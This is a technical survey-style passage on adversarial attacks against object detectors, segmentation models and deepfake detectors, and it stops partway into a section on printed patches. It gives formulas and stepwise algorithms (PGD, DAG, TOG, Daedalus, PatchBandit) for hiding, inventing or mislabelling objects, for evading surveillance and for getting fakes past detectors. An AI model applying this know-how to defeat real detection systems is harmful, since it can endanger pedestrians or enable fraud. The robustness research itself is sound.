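# Adversarial attacks on object detectors, semantic segmentation models and deepfake detectors

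## What the three kinds of system compute and how attacks on them are measured

An adversarial attack on a vision model is a deliberate change to an image, or to the scene it shows, that makes the model give a wrong output but looks much the same to a person. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013 in image classifiers, which give a whole picture a single label. Researchers have since extended these attacks to many other models. Object detectors draw a box around each object in a picture and name it, and are used in driving, robotics and surveillance. Semantic segmentation models label every pixel, for instance as road, pavement or pedestrian. Deepfake detectors judge whether a face, an image or a voice is genuine or machine-made.

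Attacks on object detectors, semantic segmentation models and deepfake detectors use mostly the same mathematics, but the attacker has to corrupt a different output in each case, so what counts as success also differs.

### Object detectors

Most object detectors begin with far more candidate boxes than there are objects in the picture. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each candidate by its coordinates, an objectness score (how likely the box is to hold any object) and one class score per category. The detector multiplies the objectness score by the class score to get a confidence, and drops every candidate whose confidence is below a threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually cover the same object, so a last step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), keeps the most confident one and deletes the boxes that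 overlap it too much.

Suppose a candidate box on a pedestrian has an objectness of 0.9 and a person score of 0.8. Its confidence is their product, 0.72, well above a threshold of 0.25. An attack that cuts the objectness to 0.3 lowers the confidence to 0.24, so the detector discards the box. The pedestrian disappears from the output only if the attack also pushes every other candidate box for the pedestrian below the threshold, because otherwise the detector outputs the next-best box instead.

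Older designs such as Faster R-CNN work in two stages, first proposing regions and then classifying them. One-stage designs, such as the widely used YOLO family, predict boxes and classes together. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that most object detectors built from convolutional networks still need non-maximum suppression (NMS), though YOLO26 does not.

*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, a detector that does not need non-maximum suppression (NMS), the step that removes duplicate boxes. DETR outputs a fixed number of predictions all at once. During training, a matching algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairs that best match the objects' classes and boxes overall. The correct answer for every unpaired prediction is "no object", so a second box on the same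 pedestrian counts as an error. The model can learn to avoid duplicates because the transformer's attention layers make each prediction depend on all the others. To hide a pedestrian from DETR, an attacker has to push the relevant predictions into the "no object" class or below the confidence threshold. Attacks that rely on disrupting NMS do not work on DETR.

### Segmentation models

Semantic segmentation classifies every pixel in an image. The model computes one score per class for each pixel and assigns the class with the highest score, so an image of 512 by 512 pixels involves 262,144 decisions. Neighbouring pixels share most of the features that the network computes, so one perturbation can change the predicted class across large areas at once. Promptable segmentation models, such as Meta's SAM, outline whatever a prompt such as a click, a box or a phrase indicates, instead of using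 a fixed list of classes.

### Deepfake detectors

A deepfake detector usually has the simplest output of the three, a probability p that the input is fake, which it compares with a threshold τ. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, write the decision as a margin:

m(x) = logit(p(x)) − logit(τ), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

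A margin of zero or more means "fake". With a threshold of 0.5, a face that scores 0.9 has a margin of about 2.2, and the attacker tries to push the margin below zero. The margin also depends on the threshold, so raising the threshold lets more fakes through even without an attack.

Facial fakes come in four broad kinds. A face swap puts one person's identity on another person's head. Reenactment keeps the identity but takes the expression and movement from someone else. Whole-face synthesis generates the face of no real person, and editing alters attributes such as age or hair. Each kind leaves different traces. Mamede and colleagues trained 60 deepfake detectors, some on a single kind of fake and some on all four, and scored them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine image (50% is guessing). Detectors trained on one kind averaged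 93.1% on that kind. On a mixture of all four, the 60 detectors averaged 75.3%. Many deepfake detectors therefore miss a substantial share of fakes even without an attack, which makes successful attacks harder to count.

### Computing an adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make a model err, and the attacker needs a limit on its size. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the three usual measures of size: the number of pixels changed (L0), the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images (L2), and the largest change to any single value (L∞). Under the L∞ measure, the limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. Digital images commonly store 256 brightness levels per colour channel, so the common budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full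 range.

The cheapest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed the gradient of the model's loss L (its measure of error) with respect to the image x, with the correct answer y and the model's parameters θ held fixed. The sign of the gradient gives, for each pixel value, the direction that makes the error worse. The gradient-sign attack moves every value by the whole budget in that direction:

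x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average magnitude m. Moving each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn, which grows with the size of the image even when ε is fixed. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with an average magnitude of 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the sum changes by about 47. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

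Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give it in this form:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π clips the result back to within ε of the original image. For example, a pixel value starts at 0.500, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value goes to 0.508, 0.516, 0.524 and then 0.531, which is its limit. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, but clipping returns it to 0.531. If the sign flips, the value moves back, which cannot happen in the one-step attack.

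Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture holds less well when PGD is implemented carelessly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can vanish when a model is very confident. Multiplying all of a model's raw class scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it can stall the attack and make the model look robust.

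One remedy is to attack the raw scores directly. The Carlini-Wagner margin attack works on the gap between the score of the correct class, z_y, and the best score among the others:

margin loss = (highest zᵢ with i ≠ y) − z_y

The loss is positive when the model is wrong. The original version aims at a chosen wrong class and balances this kind of gap against the size of the perturbation. It showed that a weak attack can make a defence look much stronger than it is. Earlier attacks succeeded against defensive distillation only 0.5% of the time, while Carlini and Wagner's succeeded every time.

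Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's output scores. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the shortfall exceeded 10%. Not every study that reports AutoAttack results runs all four attacks. One of the PGD losses needs at least three classes, so Mamede and colleagues had to leave out the attack that uses it when testing deepfake detectors, which have two.

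A perturbation tuned to one exact image file often fails once someone rotates, rescales or photographs the picture. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced, puts those changes inside the optimisation. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t and looks for the altered image x′ that does best on average:

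maximise over x′: E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn at random from T

The first term is the log-probability of the wrong answer y* that the attacker wants. The second, weighted by λ, penalises visible difference. At every step the algorithm samples new transformations and averages over them. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a texture computed this way, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2. A baseball meant to pass for an espresso was labelled an espresso in 59 of 100.

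An attack that must withstand a wider range of transformations generally needs a larger perturbation, and it is robust only within the range chosen. The EOT attack that Mamede and colleagues ran covers rotations of up to 3 degrees and shifts of up to 3% of the image, far less than the variation among photographs of a turtle taken from all sides. EOT is also commonly used to make adversarial patches, which are patterns confined to one region but otherwise unrestricted that an attacker can print and place in a scene.

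### What the attacker knows

The formulas above need gradients, which are available only to a white-box attacker, who can read the target model's parameters. A black-box attacker has two main options, both included in the taxonomy in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025). A query attack sends images to the model and uses its outputs. It is score-based if the outputs include confidence values, and decision-based if they give only the final label. A transfer attack doesn't need to query the target, because the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and relies on it also working on the target. Cao and colleagues point out that query attacks can take many attempts, which costs money and may raise an alarm. Transfer attacks avoid both problems, but their success depends heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

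White-box results are best read as an estimate of the worst case. A low success rate for transfer attacks is weaker evidence of safety, because a different surrogate might have produced a more successful attack. Some studies average the success rate over many surrogates, while others count an image as fooled if a perturbation from any surrogate works, which gives an equal or higher rate.

### Scores and success rates

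Most scores for object detectors and segmentation models are based on intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one shifted sideways by 50, overlap in 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33. An object detector's box normally counts as correct if it has the right label and an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box, so the shifted box would count as a miss.

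For segmentation, IoU compares the pixels that the model assigns to a class with the pixels that belong to it, and mIoU averages the result over classes. This average can hide a dangerous failure. On a street dataset with 19 classes, an attack that erases every pedestrian and leaves the rest of the map almost intact lowers mIoU by little more than 5 points. mIoU is also of little use for ranking models when an attack drives nearly all their scores close to zero. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, found that 20 attack steps at ε = 8/255 made almost all the segmentation models fail completely.

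Evaluating object detectors also requires precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the model finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over classes. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports two common versions of mAP, one at an IoU of 0.5 and a stricter one averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The YOLO26 models score between 40.9 and 57.5 on COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday photographs.

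The other main measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal. For classifiers, the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines ASR as the share of adversarial images that the model gets wrong. For object detectors the goal varies, and a large drop in mAP does not show that objects have disappeared from the detector's output. *BadDet+* (2026) re-examined a backdoor attack, which plants a hidden trigger during training. On Faster R-CNN the trigger cut mAP to 3.75, but the attack succeeded in only 44.35% of cases.

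Cao and colleagues explain that such a gap can arise when an attack breaks one good box into several poor ones, or shrinks it until its IoU falls below 0.5. Both greatly lower the score, though a car would probably still brake for a pedestrian who is only partly boxed. They therefore proposed counting a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches them. One printed-style patch, computed on YOLO v2 and tested on YOLO v3, had an ASR of 52.28% under the usual rule and 36.16% under theirs.

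Cao and colleagues' rule also counts images instead of people, and one hidden person is enough for an image to count as a success. This can raise the measured success rate. A patch computed on YOLO v3 and tested on YOLO v4 scores 35.34% under this supposedly stricter rule, against 30.32% under ordinary ASR. If a patch hides four of the five people in a photograph, the attack scores 80% when counted by person. Under Cao and colleagues' rule, the image is a full success, provided no remaining box touches one of the hidden four. The same image is a failure under the definition of global disappearance in *DETOUR* (2026), which requires that the object detector find none of the objects.

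Papers also differ in what they compare an attacked detector's predictions with. Cao and colleagues use the detector's own output on the clean image as the correct answer, so every model starts with a perfect score. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses the dataset's ground-truth boxes, so an mAP of 30 after an attack is not directly comparable between the two papers.

The main difficulty in measuring attacks on deepfake detectors is choosing the denominator. Suppose a detector catches 80 of 100 fakes before an attack and only 20 of those 80 afterwards, while still missing the 20 it missed at first. It now misclassifies 80% of the fakes, and its recall has fallen by 60 points. Among the fakes first caught, the ASR is 60 out of 80, or 75%, which is the figure given by Mamede and colleagues' formula. If a weaker detector catches 40 of the 100 fakes before the attack and 10 afterwards, the ASR is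 again 75%, but 90% of the fakes get through and recall has fallen by only 30 points.

Counting only the inputs that a model first got right excludes its ordinary mistakes from the attack's success rate, but it also means that each model is tested on a different set of images. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which tests small vision-language models with patches, counts a failure only where the model still located the target under a matched plain grey patch. This excludes failures caused merely by covering part of the object. With no patch, one of its models located the pedestrian in only 27.6% of the street images, while most of the others did so in well over 65%. The attack success rate for that model is therefore based on far fewer images, which are probably also easier.

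## Pixel changes that make an object detector miss, invent or mislabel objects

To fool a classifier, an attacker has to change one decision per image, but an object detector makes thousands of decisions. Many of them concern the same object, so if an attack suppresses the best box, the detector can still use the next-best one. Most of the attacks below make all the relevant boxes fail together, and some exploit the large number of boxes to attack the system.

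### Fooling every candidate at once

*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) treats object detection as a very large number of classifications on one image. A segmentation model classifies each of an image's K pixels, but the number of possible object boxes grows with K². Even a 100-by-100 image, with 10,000 pixels, has about 25.5 million possible boxes.

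Two-stage models such as Faster R-CNN reduce this number because their first stage, the region proposal network, passes only a few hundred promising regions (proposals) to the second. But the proposals depend on the image, which creates a new difficulty for the attacker. An attack may make the model misclassify all 300 proposals from the clean image, but the altered image may then produce a slightly different set, which the model classifies correctly.

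Xie and colleagues' algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), works as follows:

1. The attacker loosens the duplicate-removal step inside the region proposal network, raising its IoU threshold from 0.70 to 0.90. The network now discards a proposal only if it overlaps a better one almost completely, so the average number of proposals rises from about 300 to about 3,000. DAG keeps those that overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and give that object's class a confidence above 0.1.
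2. DAG chooses a wrong label for each proposal by shuffling the list of classes at random, once per image. Every "dog" proposal might get the label "train", for example.
3. For each proposal tₙ that the model still classifies correctly, DAG takes the score of the true class minus the score of the chosen wrong class, and adds these gaps up:

 L = Σ [ f_true(X, tₙ) − f_wrong(X, tₙ) ]

4. DAG computes the gradient of this sum with respect to the image X and takes a step that lowers it. It scales each step so that the largest change to any pixel value is half a brightness level out of 255.
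5. DAG runs the model on the new image, drops the proposals that the model now gets wrong, and returns to step 3. It stops when no correct proposals are left, or after 150 steps.

Dropping the fooled proposals saves computation and keeps the attack focused on the proposals that are still classified correctly. Suppose two proposals cover the same dog, one with a gap of 4 and the other with a gap of 0.5. The second is fooled after a few steps. If it stayed in the sum, the algorithm could keep lowering the total by making the second proposal more wrong, while the first stayed correct and the detector still reported the dog.

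DAG attacks a large number of proposals because the set of proposals changes as the image is altered. With 3,000 proposals, almost any box the network might produce for the altered image lies within a few pixels of one that DAG has already made it misclassify, and the error tends to carry over to the new box. Xie and colleagues tested this by varying the threshold and found that the attack grew stronger as the number of proposals rose.

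DAG lowered the mAP of four versions of Faster R-CNN on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard dataset with 20 object classes. One version built on the VGG-16 network fell from 69.14 to 5.92. The other three started between 58.70 and 72.07 and ended between 1.95 and 3.61. The attack took an average of 41 to 47 steps, and fewer than 1% of images still had correct proposals when the algorithm reached its step limit. DAG has no fixed perturbation budget, but its changes had a root-mean-square size of less than one brightness level.

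As a control, Xie and colleagues shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation, which keeps every value but destroys the pattern. The VGG-16 model then scored 68.68, almost the same as on clean images, so noise alone does not explain the models' errors.

### Choosing the kind of error

DAG causes random errors and needs region proposals, which one-stage models such as YOLO do not have. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) removed both limits with a family of attacks based on the model's training loss.

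Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on fixed images. TOG (short for targeted adversarial objectness gradient) keeps the weights W fixed and adjusts the image, using the same clipped steps as PGD:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α · sign(∇ₓ L*(xₜ; O*, W)) )

Here O* is the list of objects the attacker wants the model to report, and L* is the loss that measures how far the model is from reporting it. YOLOv3's training loss adds up errors in objectness, box position and size, and class labels. The attacks in this family differ in their O* and L*.

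In a **vanishing** attack, the attacker sets O* to the empty list. With no objects to match, the loss no longer includes the position and class terms or the part of the objectness term that rewards finding real objects. The remaining term penalizes every candidate's objectness score C in proportion to −log(1 − C). A candidate with an objectness of 0.9 contributes 2.30 to the loss and one with 0.1 contributes only 0.11, so the attack puts the most weight on the most confident candidates. It lowers all the scores together, including those of the second-best and third-best boxes that NMS would otherwise have deleted.

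**Fabrication.** The attacker uses the model's own detections on the clean image as O* and changes the image's pixels to increase the loss. The model then reports many objects that are not there. A follow-up paper, *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), uses a simpler version that increases the objectness loss from the vanishing attack, so that objectness rises everywhere.

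**Mislabelling.** O* is again the list of clean detections, with the same boxes but a wrong class for each. Chow and colleagues tried both the class the model scored second highest for the object and the class it scored lowest. In one example, the model labelled a stop sign as an umbrella, while the other objects in the scene kept their labels.

The fourth attack, a universal perturbation, is meant to make the detector miss objects in any image. The attacker computes a single pattern in advance from 12,800 training images and adds it to every picture.

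Chow and colleagues gave each attack a budget of about 8/255 and ran the per-image versions for 10 steps each. The table shows the resulting mAP on PASCAL VOC and COCO. YOLOv3-D and YOLOv3-M are versions of YOLOv3, and YOLOv3-D has the larger feature-extracting network (the backbone). SSD is another one-stage model, tested with inputs of 300 and 512 pixels.

| Model and dataset | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling (second choice) | Mislabelling (least likely) | Universal |
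|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-D, VOC | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 4.58 | 1.73 | 14.16 |
| YOLOv3-M, VOC | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 3.75 | 0.45 | 20.44 |
| SSD300, VOC | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 2.81 | 0.78 | 31.80 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 2.22 | 0.77 | 46.17 |
| YOLOv3-D, COCO | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 7.02 | 0.90 | 12.73 |

The vanishing and fabrication columns show similar scores, but the attacks produce opposite outputs. A vanishing attack removes all the detector's boxes, which destroys recall, while a fabrication attack fills the image with false boxes, which destroys precision. A car relying on the detector might therefore fail to brake under a vanishing attack, or brake for an object that isn't there under a fabrication attack.

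The follow-up therefore defines a separate success rate for each goal. Vanishing succeeds for an object if no box in the attacked output, whatever its label, overlaps the object's original box enough. Mislabelling succeeds if a box stays roughly in place and carries the label the attacker chose. The fabrication rate counts whole images, and one extra box is enough for success, so a high rate is a poor measure of how many boxes the attack added.

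The universal perturbation is weaker than the per-image attacks, especially on SSD512, but much faster to apply. On YOLOv3-M, it took 8 hours to compute and then 0.00136 seconds to apply to each image, while computing a new vanishing attack took 0.37 seconds per image. The difference matters for live video, where a per-image attack can take longer than the gap between frames. Chow and colleagues call the universal perturbation a black-box attack because applying it requires no access to the model. But computing it requires the attacked model's gradients, so the figures in the table are for a white-box attack computed in advance.

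### Speed, visibility and transfer

The follow-up also compared four attacks, TOG, DAG, RAP and UEA, on the same Faster R-CNN model, which scored 67.37 on clean images. RAP disrupts the region proposal network by lowering its objectness scores and displacing its boxes. UEA trains a separate network to generate perturbations. The last column gives structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look (1 means identical).

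| Attack | mAP after attack | Seconds per image | Largest pixel change | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG (untargeted) | 2.64 | 1.68 | 8/255 | 0.862 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 7.99 | 6/255 | 0.999 |
| RAP | 4.78 | 4.04 | 21/255 | 0.994 |
| UEA | 18.07 | 0.17 | 87/255 | 0.652 |

TOG leads DAG by less than one point of mAP, although Chow and colleagues describe it as the most powerful of the four attacks. DAG's changes are much harder to see, but DAG and RAP need more than 30 steps, while TOG needs 10. UEA is the fastest because it doesn't query the target model once its generator is trained, but its perturbations are plainly visible.

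DAG's faint perturbations can lose most of their effect when an image is shrunk. Many object detectors accept images of different sizes, so an image may be resized after the attack. When Chow and colleagues computed DAG for an input of 600 by 600 pixels and then shrank the images to 300 by 300, Faster R-CNN scored 62.89, close to its clean score of 65.33 at that size. TOG lowered the same model's score to 50.15. On YOLOv3-D, a TOG attack computed at 416 pixels still cut the score from 82.71 to 25.26 when the images were shrunk to 352. Shrinking the images weakened the attacks more than enlarging them did, which Chow and colleagues attribute to the loss of fine detail.

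Transfer between models is weaker still. Xie and colleagues computed DAG perturbations on a Faster R-CNN with a small backbone, ZFNet. The perturbations lowered mAP from 61.07 to 22.15 on the same architecture trained on more data, but only from 69.14 to 66.01 on a Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone.

A shared backbone may help an attack transfer between models, but it isn't enough. Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on a segmentation model with a VGG-16 backbone, and these cut the score of the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN from 68.88 to 56.33 on a smaller set of images. They did more damage across tasks than the ZFNet perturbations did within the same task. Chow and colleagues' Faster R-CNN and SSD512 also both use VGG-16, yet TOG perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN only lowered the score of SSD512 from 79.83 to 78.09. Perturbations computed on SSD512 lowered the score of Faster R-CNN much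 more, from 67.37 to 35.98.

An attacker who doesn't know the target model can combine perturbations computed on several surrogate models. Xie and colleagues added together perturbations from two Faster R-CNN models and tested the sum on R-FCN, a detector with a different backbone, ResNet-101. The sum lowered R-FCN's mAP from 78.06 to 67.25, while the two perturbations used separately lowered it only to 74.68 and 72.78. Even with the combined perturbation, R-FCN still worked on most of the images.

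An attack transferred to another detector can also cause a different type of error from the one intended. In one of Chow and colleagues' examples, a mislabelling attack computed on SSD300 made SSD512 invent objects.

Pham, Vuong and colleagues later reported much higher transfer in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024). Their success rates reached up to 100% for white-box attacks and up to 98% for black-box attacks in tests on YOLOv8, Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and models with a Swin Transformer backbone. Their attack also increases the training loss, but it changes only the pixels inside the boxes that the model predicts. It runs the model again after each step, so it stops adding noise to an object once the model no longer detects it. It also uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign, so it makes larger changes to pixels that affect the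 loss more.

The attack has no per-pixel limit. It stops when it reaches either a chosen success rate or a chosen level of distortion, which Pham and colleagues define as one minus the correlation between the original and altered images. This makes it easy to control the trade-off between visibility and success, but the results are hard to compare with those of attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel. The distortion measure also misses some changes entirely. For example, brightening every pixel by the same amount counts as no distortion because the correlation stays at 1. The 98% is the highest figure in the study and comes from a favourable pair of models, so it is weak evidence about the average case.

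### Attacks on the filtering step

The attacks so far corrupt the scores an object detector gives its candidates. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) instead attacks non-maximum suppression (NMS), a fixed rule with no learned parameters. NMS runs separately for each class, and after deleting one box's duplicates, it repeats the process with the remaining boxes. It only works if boxes on the same object overlap heavily.

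Daedalus shrinks the boxes. If two boxes on the same car are each 100 by 100 pixels, with centres 20 pixels apart horizontally, they share 8,000 pixels out of a combined 12,000. Their IoU is 0.67, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 deletes one of them. If both shrink to 30 by 30 around the same centres, they share 300 pixels out of 1,500. The IoU drops to 0.2 and NMS keeps both, and if they shrink to less than 20 pixels wide, they no longer overlap.

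The boxes also have to pass the confidence threshold, so the attack raises their confidence at the same time. The cheapest of Wang and colleagues' three loss functions averages the following over all boxes of the class under attack:

(confidence − 1)² + (box area / image area)²

The first term is smallest when the confidence is 1, and the second is smallest when the box has no area. The other two loss functions use the overlaps between boxes or the distances between their centres, so they need a calculation for every pair of boxes. There can be a very large number of pairs, because YOLOv3 produces 10,647 candidate boxes per image, three for every cell of three grids that measure 13, 26 and 52 cells across. Shrinking every box has nearly the same effect without the pairwise calculations.

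Wang and colleagues found that 99.9% of the detector's boxes under the Daedalus attack were false positives and that mAP fell to 0. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, Daedalus sets no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation and searches for a small one that fools the detector.

Wang and colleagues also examined 1,696 object detection projects on GitHub to see how an attacker might guess which model a target uses. They found that 1,561 used one of seven models, many with the same downloaded parameters. An attacker who computes one perturbation against several popular models therefore has a fair chance of including the target, and if so, the attack is no longer really black-box. The data are from 2019 and cover public code, so they may not describe commercial systems today.

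Flooding NMS can also slow it down, and two later attacks, Phantom Sponges and Overload, are designed mainly to cause this delay. Their perturbations push many candidates over the confidence threshold, so NMS has more boxes to compare. Phantom Sponges uses a universal perturbation that is also designed to preserve the real detections, which makes the attack less likely to be noticed.

The cost depends on how much the boxes overlap. If 100 boxes all sit on one object, NMS compares the best one with the other 99, deletes them and finishes. If none of the 100 overlap, it deletes nothing and has to compare every pair:

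number of comparisons = n(n − 1) / 2

For 100 boxes this gives 4,950 comparisons, and for 10,000 boxes about 50 million, roughly ten thousand times as many. If all 10,647 of YOLOv3's candidates passed the threshold in the same class without overlapping, NMS would make about 57 million comparisons. The delay in seconds depends on the hardware and on how the software makes the comparisons. Capping the number of boxes that enter NMS also caps the delay.

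Object detectors without NMS, such as DETR and YOLO26, have no such step to flood. DETR also makes a fixed number of predictions, so an attack cannot increase that number. These detectors can still make other errors. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* includes an example in which an ordinary PGD attack makes Deformable DETR, a later relative of DETR, detect objects that are not in the picture.

### Attacks by query

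An attacker who can only send images and read the results learns less from an object detector than from a classifier. A classifier's scores change a little with every change to the image, but an object detector returns only the boxes that passed the confidence threshold and survived NMS, so the attacker cannot see the next-best box that would replace a current one.

The Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack (2022) uses random search. It changes several rectangular areas of the image at a time and keeps the changes that help the attack. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) introduced PatchBandit, which pastes a single small square patch into a digital image and searches jointly for its best position, pattern and size.

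PatchBandit starts with a small patch. In each round it picks a position from a grid, favouring places near an object, areas with a lot of texture, and the kinds of position that worked in earlier rounds. It then tests random variations on the pattern, measures how much each one lowers the confidence of the most confident class in the picture, and moves the pattern towards the variations that lowered it most. This gives a rough estimate of the gradient from scores alone. If several rounds bring no improvement, it enlarges the patch.

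MohajerAnsari and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the top class's confidence falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. By this measure, PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a detector built on a vision transformer. The median patch covered 8.3% of the image for YOLOv5 and YOLOS, and 0.9% for Faster R-CNN.

The paper's main results give median query counts of 1,079 for YOLOv5 and 177 for Faster R-CNN, but a later comparison of patch sizes gives 49 and 8 for the same attacks. Each larger number is exactly 22 times the smaller one, plus one, so the smaller numbers are probably rounds of 22 queries each. Both tables give 290 for YOLOS. If 290 is also a number of rounds, the true median is about 6,400 queries, and YOLOS, a transformer, took many more queries to attack than the other two models.

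MohajerAnsari and colleagues base their main efficiency claim on a comparison of 49 queries with about 110,000 for an earlier black-box patch, a reduction they describe as more than three orders of magnitude. With 1,079 queries instead of 49, the reduction is about a hundredfold. The comparison is also uneven because the earlier patch was universal, so an attacker could reuse it on new images without further queries, whereas PatchBandit starts again with every image.

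Larger patches need fewer queries. With a fixed patch of 160 by 160 pixels, covering about 15% of the image, the median for YOLOv5 fell to 133 queries and the success rate to 71.1%. A fixed patch of 80 by 80 pixels succeeded on only 48.2% of images. A large patch may work partly by covering the object, and the published tables include no plain grey patch for comparison. The success test covers only the top class, so the detector may still report other objects in the image.

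Even a thousand queries are few for an attacker with free access to a model, and would take under a minute at the speeds Chow and colleagues measured for YOLOv3.

### Whether newer architectures hold up better

Most of the attacks above were first measured on models from 2015 to 2018. DetecBench, the object detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, is the broadest test of later designs. It covers 61 detectors, from Faster R-CNN to transformer models from 2023 and 2024. The benchmark attacks each one with PGD and with BIM, a version of PGD that starts from the clean image instead of a random point nearby, and records the lower of the two mAP scores. Both attacks run for 20 steps at ε = 8/255, although they had largely stopped improving after 10 steps.

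Object detectors have become much more accurate on clean images over the years, but their accuracy under attack has not improved as much. In the benchmark, accuracy on clean images was at most weakly related to accuracy under attack. Models that find objects through attention, as DETR does, were the most accurate type on clean images, but under attack they did no better than older designs, apart from a few with large Swin Transformer backbones.

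The object detectors that stood out on both measures included DDQ-DETR and DINO, which are descendants of DETR; RTMDet, a one-stage convolutional design; and GLIP. GLIP is an open-vocabulary detector, which looks for whatever a text phrase describes instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. All of them did well only with a large backbone. The paper also names a second open-vocabulary model, MM Grounding DINO, among the strong performers under attack, but says elsewhere that there wasn't enough computing power to attack it. GLIP's result is therefore more dependable, but one model is too few to show that open-vocabulary training itself makes object detectors harder to attack.

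Models with transformer backbones were slightly more robust overall than those with convolutional ones, but the combination of detector and backbone seems to matter at least as much. TOOD, a one-stage detector, was relatively robust with a Swin transformer backbone but among the least robust of all with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional backbone. Larger models tended to be moderately more robust. CenterNet with the small ResNet-18 backbone was consistently among the least robust, but some larger models did worse than smaller ones.

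PatchBandit's lower success rate on YOLOS agrees with the benchmark results, even though it is a very different kind of attack. Neither result amounts to protection, since PatchBandit still succeeded on well over half of the images.

Even the modest differences in DetecBench call for caution. The benchmark uses general-purpose attacks so that all 61 models are treated alike, and it is meant to rank them rather than establish their absolute scores. An attack designed for a particular architecture, as DAG is for detectors that use region proposals, might change the order. The same team saw a ranking change when it tested segmentation models. One model looked slightly more robust than its rivals under the standard attack, but did worse than one of them when the attack ran for longer with a smaller budget.

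DetecBench also tested the models on images with blur, noise, fog and similar faults. Transformer backbones did clearly better on these images than most convolutional ones. But the benchmark found no correlation between a model's score on these images and its score under attack, so testing on them can't replace testing against attacks.

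## Printed patches and clothing that hide people from object detectors

The pixel changes in the previous section require access to the image file. Someone trying to avoid detection by a surveillance camera usually controls only what appears in front of the camera, so they need an attack they can hold or wear. An adversarial patch suits this purpose because its colours can be as strong as the attacker likes, but it still has to work when the light, the distance and the person's pose change.

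### Computing a printable patch

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a patch of about 40 by 40 centimetres, mounted on cardboard, for a person to hold in front of their body. Earlier physical attacks on object detectors had mostly targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas a single patch for people has to work despite differences in clothing, size and pose.

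The attack is a white-box attack on YOLOv2. It starts from random pixels and repeats these steps:

1. YOLOv2 finds the people in a set of pedestrian photographs.
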